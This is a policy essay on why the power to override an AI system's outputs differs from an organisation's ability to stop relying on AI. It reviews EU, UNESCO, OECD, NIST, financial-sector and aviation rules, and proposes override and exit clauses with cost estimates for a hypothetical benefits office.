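The European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reported that existing law in many sectors didn't specifically cover human oversight, which helped make the case for a new rule. Griesel and Matschak's *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (2025) summarises the kinds of oversight the White Paper suggested, each of which concerns one output or one running system. A person could approve an output before it takes effect, review it afterwards, or monitor the system and switch it off. Designers could also build in limits at which the system hands a decision to a person.

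The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The table follows five ideas from the 2019 Communication through that proposal to the law.

| Idea | 2019 Communication | 2021 proposal | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not using the system in a particular situation | Part of human-in-command | In Article 14 | In Article 14 |
| Overriding | A decision made by the system | The system's output | The system's output |
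| Reversing | Errors and unintended consequences, where possible | The system's output | The system's output |
| Overseeing economic and societal impact | Part of human-in-command | Not in Article 14 | Not in Article 14; a recital mentions monitoring long-term effects on society |
| Fallback plan | Systems "must ensure" one | Optional, in Article 15 | Optional, in Article 15 |

The oversight rule kept the power over particular situations almost word for word but dropped the duty to look at the economy and society. The fallback plan, once required, became optional. Between 2021 and the final text, legislators also softened how well overseers must understand a system, from "fully" to "properly", and added that a stop button should halt it in a safe state. Neither change affects whether an office can work without the system.

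The stated purpose of oversight also changed. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness in the AI Act, notes that the 2019 guidelines connected oversight with human autonomy, whereas the Act directs it at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Autonomy would have been easier to extend to ending reliance on AI, because people who can't do without a system have lost a choice even if it never harms them.

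These texts record what changed but not why. The drafters may have found societal impact too vague for a rule that inspectors must enforce, or thought other laws covered it. Nothing in the wording shows they believed that a power to override AI outputs would keep it possible to stop relying on AI.

### What other documents say about the two powers

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021, comes closest to asserting the inference. In paragraph 36, UNESCO accepts that people may choose to rely on AI because it works well, but adds that "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans". UNESCO's reason is that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability.

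The sentence could be a rule that people, not machines, should decide whether to hand over control. The benefits office could satisfy this rule, since a minister chose to adopt the claims system. The sentence could also be a claim that people still hold the decision after handing over control, and so could take it back. That claim is false for the office, which would need 17 months to take back control. UNESCO's reason supports only the rule, because the minister stays accountable for the system in its fifth year whether or not she can do without it. But the word "remains" makes it easy to read the sentence as the claim.

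Elsewhere UNESCO treats refusing AI as a real option. It offers its principles as a basis to "accept or reject AI technologies" and opposes restricting the optional use of AI. Paragraph 35 extends oversight from individuals to "inclusive public oversight", which could in principle cover a whole sector's reliance. These paragraphs don't describe what a society would need in order to reject a technology it already relies on.

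The OECD AI Principles, revised in 2024, list overriding a system alongside decommissioning it. Under them, mechanisms should ensure that systems which risk causing undue harm can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". If anything, naming both suggests that they differ, and the list doesn't imply that an organisation able to override a system can also decommission it. However, "and/or" lets an organisation point to its override and say that repair and decommissioning weren't needed. "Safely" could cover the people who depend on the service, but the OECD doesn't say so.

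The US standards agency, NIST, separates the powers more clearly in its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. One recommended outcome, MANAGE 2.4, calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that don't perform as intended. On its own, that is a power to halt. But MANAGE 2.1 recommends that organisations consider "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" when they decide what resources to spend on managing risk, and another outcome covers phasing systems out safely. An office that followed all of these would at least have considered how else it could do the work. But it wouldn't have to keep the alternative ready, and staffing an alternative five years into using a system costs much more than considering one in the year of adoption.

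In Singapore's framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, reversibility is a property of actions. According to an opinion piece on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no, people approve an agent's actions at checkpoints, where a choice is critical or irreversible, instead of watching it continuously. Organisations also limit what the agent can technically do, and other agents watch for unusual behaviour.

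This is a sensible way to use scarce attention, but it doesn't make reliance on the agent reversible. Suppose the benefits office has an agent draft 3,000 letters a day, and a clerk can delete any draft before it goes out, so every action the agent takes is reversible. But if a person needs 20 minutes to write a letter, doing without the agent would take 1,000 hours of work a day, or 125 full-time clerks. Singapore's framework partly recognises this problem by also advising organisations to help staff keep their basic skills as agents take over entry-level tasks.

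More recent documents from governments and companies differ in the same way. The European Commission's summary of Article 14 uses the phrase "override the system", which makes the power sound larger than it is in law. In its AI Playbook, published in February 2025, the British government asks officials to keep meaningful human control at the right stages, and separately to know how to close a system down securely. That separates an override from a halt, but closing a system down securely doesn't provide anyone to do the system's work.

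Anthropic's August 2025 framework for AI agents emphasises keeping people in control, and gives the example that users can stop the company's coding agent at any time and redirect it. This is accurate, but it leaves out whether a company's programmers could still manage without the agent. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 does draw a distinction. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, and treats giving AI systems high-stakes power that could become "effectively irrevocable" as a further and more dangerous step. Anthropic was thinking about power over society, not about claims offices, but in both cases people might be able to correct an AI's actions and still be unable to take back the role they gave it.

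### How common the mistake is

| Treatment of the two powers | Documents |
| --- | --- |
| Asserts that the power to override brings the power to exit | None outright; UNESCO's paragraph 36 on one reading, and the human-in-command definition if "command" includes being able to withdraw |
| Covers overriding or halting and is silent on exit | Article 14 and the Commission's summary of it; the British playbook's principles on control and closure; Anthropic's agent framework |
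| Separates the two, at least in part | NIST's framework; the OECD's principle; Singapore's framework; Anthropic's constitution |

The table is weak evidence that the outright mistake is common. It covers ten documents, chosen because they are prominent or because their wording bears on the question, and only two come close to making the mistake. To estimate how often it happens, a researcher could draw 200 governance documents at random and have two people independently sort each one. UNESCO's paragraph would be a good test of whether they agree.

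There is better evidence that documents on oversight often leave out ending reliance on AI, but the omission isn't a mistake in itself. The mistake happens when someone assumes that because staff can override a system's outputs, the organisation could also stop using the system. For example, if a member of parliament asks whether the benefits office could stop using its claims system, and the minister answers that staff can override every decision, she has made that assumption even though no guideline told her to.

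### Possible explanations

Some of the confusion probably comes from shared words. In the 2021 proposal, the Commission listed criteria for adding new uses of AI to the high-risk category. They included how easily people could reverse an outcome, and how far the people who might be harmed depended on that outcome because they couldn't reasonably opt out. In the benefits office, these criteria would apply to a claimant and the refusal of her claim, not to the office's own dependence on the system. An official who searched the text for "dependent" and "reversible" would find both words and might conclude that the proposal had dealt with the office's dependence. "Control" is also ambiguous, since it can mean correcting one decision or deciding whether to have the system at all.

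The Act's origin in product-safety law explains Article 14 better than vocabulary does, since the drafters were careful to write "output". A regulator who checks one product at a time can ask whether a claims system has an override, but the ability to decide claims without the system belongs to the office, which may use five systems from five providers. The 2019 Communication also let developers make up for weak oversight with more testing and stricter governance. That is reasonable if the aim is a safe product, but testing doesn't train caseworkers to decide claims without the system.

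This is only part of the explanation, because documents written for governments don't always do better than documents written for developers. Smuha notes that the 2019 guidelines were for people and organisations that develop, deploy or use AI, while the group wrote separate policy recommendations for governments and EU institutions. That division fits the explanation, since a single developer can't preserve a profession. But UNESCO addresses its Recommendation to member states, which do fund colleges and public offices, and the Recommendation contains the sentence that is easiest to misread.

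Drafters have another reason to prefer an override, which is that it is easier to inspect than an exit. An auditor can open a refused claim on a screen, change the decision, and watch the payment program accept it in five minutes. To inspect an exit, she would have to stop the system for weeks. An override is also easier to inspect than effective oversight, which takes an experiment of the kind Langer and colleagues describe to confirm. Ease of inspection can't explain the wording of the 2019 guidelines or UNESCO's Recommendation, which are voluntary and had no auditors to satisfy. Rarely used abilities can also be inspected, as hospitals do when they test their emergency generators.

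Drafters also tend to mistake authority for ability. Griesel and Matschak report that in 2021 the Commission reviewed its plan for AI and concluded that in policing, migration and asylum, AI should only assist and a person should always make the final decision. It also wanted doctors to make the final decision on treatment. A doctor can hold that authority and still be unable to read a scan if the software fails. The writer on Digi.no describes people who carry the responsibility without real ability to steer, and wants Norway to make organisations document their control, not merely the presence of a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns organisations against adding a person to a decision to deflect accountability for the system. This explanation fits UNESCO's paragraph best, because UNESCO reasons there from who is responsible to who decides.

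The Act's assessments also come before first use, when the benefits office still has its 200 caseworkers, so a manager's statement that "we can return to manual processing" is true when written. Nobody has to update it as the caseworkers leave. The White Paper and UNESCO both call for oversight throughout a system's life, but that oversight covers only the system, and a claims system can perform equally well for ten years while the office loses the ability to replace it.

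An override also reassures people. Green argued that oversight policies can legitimise flawed algorithms in this way, and the economist Johannes Walter complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about AI once a person is overseeing it. Reassurance has some value to governments that want people to use AI. In its 2019 Communication, the Commission wrote that respect for fundamental values "facilitates acceptance by the public" and gives European companies a competitive advantage, and it described a plan to raise investment in AI to at least €20 billion a year. Officials with that aim have little reason to spend much time on how to remove the technology.

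A motive to reassure doesn't prove that drafters acted on it. Smuha reports that some commenters found the draft guidelines too negative about AI and others found them too optimistic, and that the experts were similarly divided. Reassurance may better explain why readers don't notice that provisions for ending reliance on AI are missing than why drafters left them out.

### Individual harm, societal harm and the case for Article 14

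Smuha returned to the subject in a 2021 article on AI's societal harm, distinguishing harm to individuals, to groups of individuals, and to society. She argued that policymakers often overlook societal harm, which can't be reduced to the other two, and that remedies for individual harm may not work against it. Environmental law faces the same difficulty. Smoke from one factory may not injure any neighbour badly enough for a lawsuit, even as the city's air gets worse.

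Losing the ability to work without AI would fit her third category. Suppose the claims system decides every claim correctly for ten years, so reviewers have nothing to override, but by the end the country has hardly anyone who can decide a claim by hand. Everyone who might need the benefit has lost some security, including people who have never applied. A right to have a person review one's own case wouldn't help them, because no case has been decided wrongly.

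Smuha looked to environmental law for remedies. She proposed mandatory impact assessments open to public comment, independent monitoring of AI's effects on society, and rights to information, participation and access to the courts that don't depend on showing personal harm. She was not writing specifically about ending reliance on AI, but her proposals apply easily to it. A public monitor could report each year how many people in the country can still decide a benefits claim without AI and how many are training to do so. The public could then see the skill being lost while there were still people who could teach it.

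Article 14 can reasonably leave out whether an office could stop relying on a system, because its aim is to limit the risks of using one. It helps a reviewer stop a wrong refusal before a claimant loses her flat, which is worth doing even if the office can never give the system up. A duty to keep caseworkers also wouldn't belong in Article 14, because the article mainly binds the provider, who doesn't employ them.

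One reply is that the two kinds of harm overlap. If the system fails and 2,680 claims a day go undecided, individuals will be unable to pay their rent, and some may lose their homes. But they would suffer because the office had no fallback, and a rule about its staffing and budget would protect them better than a longer Article 14.

The defence doesn't extend to the human-in-command definition, which was presented as covering economic and societal impact. It also doesn't justify citing compliance with Article 14 as evidence that an organisation can stop using AI, because compliance can't show that if the article has a different purpose. To answer the member of parliament accurately, a minister would need to say both that staff can change any decision the system makes and that the office would need 17 months to decide claims without it.

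## Rules that require the ability to work without AI

A few laws and guidelines call for organisations to prepare for losing a system. They come mostly from finance, aviation and public administration, and were usually written with a failed supplier, a broken autopilot or a citizen without a computer in mind.

### The EU's rule for banks

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other regulated financial companies in the EU. It aims to ensure that these firms can withstand and recover from disruptions to information and communication technology, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. That technology would normally include an AI model that a bank rents from a vendor over the internet.

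Article 28(8) covers services that support a "critical or important" function. According to the full text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a firm must have an exit strategy that allows for the supplier failing, the service getting worse, or the contract ending. The firm must be able to leave the contract without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming the continuity and quality of its service to clients. It must test its exit plans sufficiently and review them periodically. It must plan how to move the service and its data to other suppliers or bring them in-house, and keep contingency measures ready. These requirements are much stronger than the AI Act's wording, which makes backup plans optional.

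But a bank can meet all of it by moving from one AI to another. Suppose a bank uses one vendor's model to score 5,000 loan applications a day and has let its loan officers go. Its exit plan names a second vendor. Each quarter the bank runs the second vendor's model on old applications and compares the scores, and once a year it switches to that model for a weekend. If the first vendor fails, the bank can change models without customers noticing. The bank could also bring the service in-house by running a downloaded model on its own servers, but under either plan it would still have nobody who can assess a borrower.

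The condition about quality may even discourage a bank from planning to use people. If a loan officer takes two days to do what the model does in a minute, a supervisor could see the delay as harm to clients. The article doesn't forbid using loan officers, since "alternative solutions" is broad enough to include them. Having them work by hand for a few days would be a natural contingency measure.

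Two neighbouring articles help a firm leave a supplier. Under Article 29, a firm must consider before signing whether the supplier would be hard to replace, though it may sign anyway. Under Article 30, contracts for critical functions must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service. This is valuable because no queue builds up during an exit if the old system is still running, as in the benefits office calculation. But a transition clause would not have helped in June 2026, when a government order led Anthropic to disable two models at once.

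DORA therefore protects the firm and its clients, and through them the financial system, from the loss of a supplier. It doesn't protect a society's ability to lend money without AI. Article 28(8) also doesn't apply to a model that a bank builds and runs itself.

### What financial authorities have said

Financial authorities have worried publicly about dependence on AI suppliers since DORA took effect, and most of their remedies also concern suppliers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial regulators, surveyed its members in early 2025. According to the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), developing generative models internally would be so expensive that firms often have to choose between outside models and no generative AI. The report found little evidence that authorities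 were examining in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service.

The FSB suggested ways to measure this, such as the cost and time of switching between AI services and the number of competing suppliers. A bank could do well on all of these measures even if it had no loan officers left to do the work without AI. The FSB also cited a British survey in which the three most-used model suppliers made up 44% of those that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. But the FSB thought firms were still making limited use of generative AI for critical functions. If so, most of them could have kept a fallback cheaply then, because they still had the staff.

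*Common tech dependencies could amplify financial system risks* (Panda, 2026) reports that Rohit Jain, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India, warned in a September speech that a disruption at one cloud or model supplier could spread to many institutions at once. Jain also described a regulator's version of Collingridge's dilemma, in which rules written too early may not fit the technology, but if regulators wait too long, it may already be deeply embedded. In December, South African regulators asked whether their outsourcing rules suit AI vendors and raised the idea of a category of systemically important AI suppliers that would face closer scrutiny, according to Head Topics' *SA Regulators Probe AI Vendor Concentration Risks in Finance*.

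In November, the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that heavy reliance on a small cluster of outside providers adds to operational risk. Its researchers called for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The British trade association techUK instead favored competition and a wider choice of suppliers in a paper published the same month, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026).

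CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports that about a fifth of the cyber incidents at euro zone banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 began with outside providers. The ECB still thought large providers could make banks more resilient, because they have early access to the most capable models and know how to use them. The article also reports a suggestion that authorities tell customers to hold "sufficient cash" in case an AI-powered attack hits their bank. Customers could use cash to buy food while their bank's computers are down, but it would not help the bank make loans.

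### Flying by hand

Aviation regulators go further than financial regulators in asking people to practise without automation. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train their pilots in simulators to fly by hand at low speed, after losing reliable airspeed readings, and during instrument departures and arrivals. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a non-binding alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly manually on ordinary flights when conditions allow, because continuous use of the autopilot could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft.

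The advice to practice flying by hand is hard to follow for much of a flight. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where controllers separate aircraft by only 1,000 feet vertically, crews must normally use automatic altitude control, so they can practice mainly during the climb and descent. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA wasn't well placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand and lacked a sufficient process for assessing their manual skills.

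Which skills pilots practise also matters. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to control the aircraft, even those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Similarly, a reviewer at the benefits office might still be able to add up payslips but no longer think to ask whether a claimant has a second job.

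These rules protect the people on board by enabling a crew to finish one flight by hand, which may take a few hours. The airline uses the autopilot again on the next flight.

### Rights to a person and to a counter

Other instruments give citizens a right. In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, whose fifth principle is "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback". Under it, people should be able to opt out of an automated system and deal with a person instead, "where appropriate". If the system fails or makes a mistake, or if they want to contest its decision, they should quickly reach a person who can fix the problem.

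The Blueprint was never binding. The Trump administration took it off the White House website in January 2025, but it remains in the Biden White House archive. A March 2024 memorandum from the president's budget office required federal agencies to offer a human alternative, where practicable, for AI uses that affect people's rights. The April 2025 memorandum that replaced it kept human oversight and appeals but dropped the requirement to offer a human alternative.

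An opt-out could help an office keep a fallback, although that wasn't its purpose. If 5% of the benefits office's claimants asked for a person, caseworkers would decide 150 claims a day without AI. At eight claims each, 19 caseworkers would stay in daily practice and could train others. But the number would depend on how many claimants asked, and an office that wanted to save money could make asking difficult. Requiring human consideration after a mistake helps less, because a reviewer can provide it by reading the system's own summary and changing the result.

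In January 2024 the Brussels regional parliament adopted an ordinance that moves public services online and gives residents a right to offline alternatives. Public bodies must keep a physical reception, a telephone service and contact by post. Campaign groups had fought for the guarantee and objected to an exception for measures that would impose a disproportionate burden.

The ordinance protects a citizen who has no computer or doesn't want to use one, but it doesn't regulate how the office decides her case. If the benefits office were in Brussels, she could hand a paper form to a clerk, who could scan it and pass it to the AI system, and she would get her answer by post. The office would have complied while still depending completely on AI. It would at least have kept paper forms and some staff who talk to claimants, and it would need both to stop relying on AI.

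### A proposal to prove 72 hours without AI

A 2026 post on an online discussion forum proposes judging institutions by whether they could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, if they had to do so this week. The proposal has no legal force, and no institution has reported trying it. Its worked example is a chemical plant, where AI usually advises operators or adjusts settings on top of older control systems. Separate safety systems can shut the plant down without AI, but it is unclear whether people could keep it running without AI.

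The plant would first write down the triggers for turning the AI off or limiting it to giving advice. These would include problems with the AI, such as corrupted sensor data or unstable control actions, and conditions in the plant, such as pressure nearing the level at which the safety system shuts the plant down. It would also be enough for an operator to sense that the AI's recommendation doesn't match what she sees.

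Operators at the console could declare an AI emergency without waiting for a distant technical team. The shift supervisor would decide how long to keep the AI off and whether to shut the unit down. Security staff would investigate but could not veto an urgent safety decision.

The plant would also set a target time for reaching safe manual control, such as stabilizing the unit within 30 minutes, and time staff against it in drills. Managers would record error rates without AI and the share of staff who had taken part. Afterwards, the AI would at first return only as an adviser, while operators ran the unit by hand and compared results.

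The proposal illustrates this with a hypothetical exercise on a distillation column that AI has helped to run for three years. The participants expect to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes, but it takes much longer, and one junior operator has encountered running it without the AI only in training slides. The exercise shows what a drill might reveal, but it is not evidence of how real plants would perform.

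Such drills would protect the companies that ran them and, where a failed plant could poison its neighbours or cut off their power, the public. But a 72-hour drill only tests whether a company can survive a short halt, because staff can cancel leave and work double shifts for three days but not for a year. The suspension of Anthropic's models lasted 19 days, and the benefits office would need 17 months to replace its system for good. A company should base the length of the test on how long it would take to get the AI back or replace it.

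### Two clauses for the benefits office

None of these instruments would make the benefits office able to exit, but they contain most of the parts of a rule that would. A ministry could write the two powers as separate clauses. The first covers overriding:

> 1. An authorised reviewer may disregard, change or reverse any decision of the claims system, and the payment system must act on the change within one working day.
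> 2. The office may not stop or reduce a payment until 28 days after it has told the claimant why.
> 3. The office may not count changed decisions against a reviewer in targets, pay or promotion.

The second covers exit:

> 1. If the claims system stops without warning, the office must decide at least 250 of the most urgent claims each working day without AI, starting on the next working day.
> 2. Within 18 months of the minister deciding to stop using AI for claims, the office must decide all claims without it, at the volume, error rate and annual cost that the minister has published.
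> 3. Replacing the system with another AI system does not satisfy this clause.
> 4. The office must test its ability to meet paragraph 1 for three working days every year and publish the results. It must revise its plan for paragraph 2 whenever the number of claims or trained caseworkers changes by more than a tenth.

The figures are based on the office's situation. With one in eight of the 40 reviewers absent, the other 35 could decide 280 claims a day, so 250 leaves a small margin. Eighteen months is one month longer than the hiring plan needs. The third paragraph closes the gap in DORA, and the fourth deals with plans that were accurate when written but may no longer be.

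An auditor would ask for different evidence under each clause.

| What the auditor checks | Override clause | Exit clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the power works | A refusal that a reviewer changes on screen, and the payment that follows | Three days with the model disconnected, and a count of the claims staff decided |
| Quality | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch | A sample of the hand-made decisions, which a second caseworker decides again independently |
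| People | Authorised reviewers, their training and their minutes per case | Staff who decided a claim without AI in the past month, minus any whom another department's plan relies on |
| Records | Logs of changed decisions and the reasons | Complete files and a current manual that a caseworker from outside has used |
| Time | Days between notice and the end of payments | The hiring and training plan, recalculated from this year's claims |
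| Money and incentives | Targets and rules for bonuses | A budget commitment and the notice period in the AI contract |

Nobody can fully test the 18-month promise without carrying it out, so the auditor would have to judge it from partial evidence, such as whether the office has recently recruited and trained one group of 25.

### What a fallback costs

A three-day test would delay claimants' decisions. The 40 reviewers would decide at most 960 of the 9,000 claims that arrived, and the system would decide the other 8,040 when it came back. Checking those at five minutes each would take 670 hours, all of the reviewers' spare time for nearly ten working days. Borrowed staff would shorten the delay but cost more. When a reader of the 72-hour proposal asked for a comparison of costs and benefits, the proposer welcomed the idea but had no figures.

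The objection is strongest against a full fallback. Suppose a caseworker costs £40,000 a year. Keeping the 335 extra people the office would need costs £13.4 million a year, and if they decide claims to stay in practice, the AI system saves almost nothing. Suppose also that the ministry estimates that losing the system overnight would cause £200 million in damage. The full fallback is then worth its cost only if the chance of losing it this way is above about 1 in 15 a year.

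Cheaper measures pass the same test much more easily. Having each reviewer decide one claim a day without AI would take a tenth of their time, which costs £160,000 a year. If that keeps the office at its old pace of 10 claims per person a day, the queue after a sudden loss of the AI would peak about a sixth lower. A sixth of the damage is £33 million, so the practice pays for itself if the chance of a loss is above about 1 in 200 a year. The office could also pay 100 former caseworkers £1,000 a year each to stay on call, plus a week's wages for refresher training. This would cost less than £180,000 a year and let the office decide 1,120 claims on the day after a failure instead of 320, provided the caseworkers' new employers release them.

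All of this depends on the probability of a sudden loss, which nobody knows well. Croy made the same point about Collingridge's advice. The thresholds still give the minister a basis for debate, because she can judge whether the chance is nearer 1 in 15 or 1 in 200 without knowing it exactly.

The other serious objection is that people may do the work worse than the AI. Suppose the system gets 2% of claims wrong and caseworkers get 5% wrong. In the three-day test, caseworkers would decide 960 claims by hand and get 48 wrong, compared with about 19 for the system. The office can reduce that harm by running the system silently and having a second person review every disagreement before the decision goes out. Airlines avoid the problem by practising the most dangerous manoeuvres in simulators, and hospitals could practise on old scans.

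During a real failure, the alternative to a human decision with a 5% chance of being wrong may be no decision at all. A higher human error rate is therefore a reason to be careful about how staff practise, but a weak reason for being unable to work without AI. When the system is working, a much higher human error rate is a good reason to keep using it, because a patient whose cancer only the AI would have found does not benefit when the hospital works without it.

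### Which functions justify one

DORA requires exit plans only for critical or important functions. The definition, part of which appears in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, starts with functions whose disruption would materially impair the firm's own financial performance, then covers the continuity of its services and its compliance with financial law. For public services it makes more sense to start with the people affected, because a benefits office doesn't lose money when it fails to pay claimants. In the speech Panda reports, Jain wanted expectations to rise with the consequences of each use, so that a tool that summarises an internal document faces lighter rules than a system that approves credit on its own.

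How soon an interruption hurts people matters, and so does whether people could do the work at all. Applied to some of the functions discussed so far, these tests give different answers:

| Function | If it stops | Fallback worth keeping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking emergency calls | People may die within minutes | Enough practised dispatchers on every shift |
| Deciding benefits claims | Claimants without savings miss rent within weeks | Practised staff for urgent claims, and a tested plan for the rest |
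| Checking card payments for fraud | Shops lose sales or fraud rises within hours | Fixed rules in ordinary software, because people are too slow |
| Choosing whom to investigate for benefit fraud | Some fraud goes unpunished | A few investigators who still choose cases themselves |
| Drafting press releases | Very little | None |

A skill that takes years to teach may deserve protection even if an interruption does little harm at first, because there may be nobody left to teach it by the time the harm grows. Ten benefits offices could share the cost of one reserve of caseworkers and trainers, provided their systems are unlikely to fail at the same time. If all ten run on the same model, a single failure would leave them 3,350 people short, and a reserve of 335 would cover only one office.
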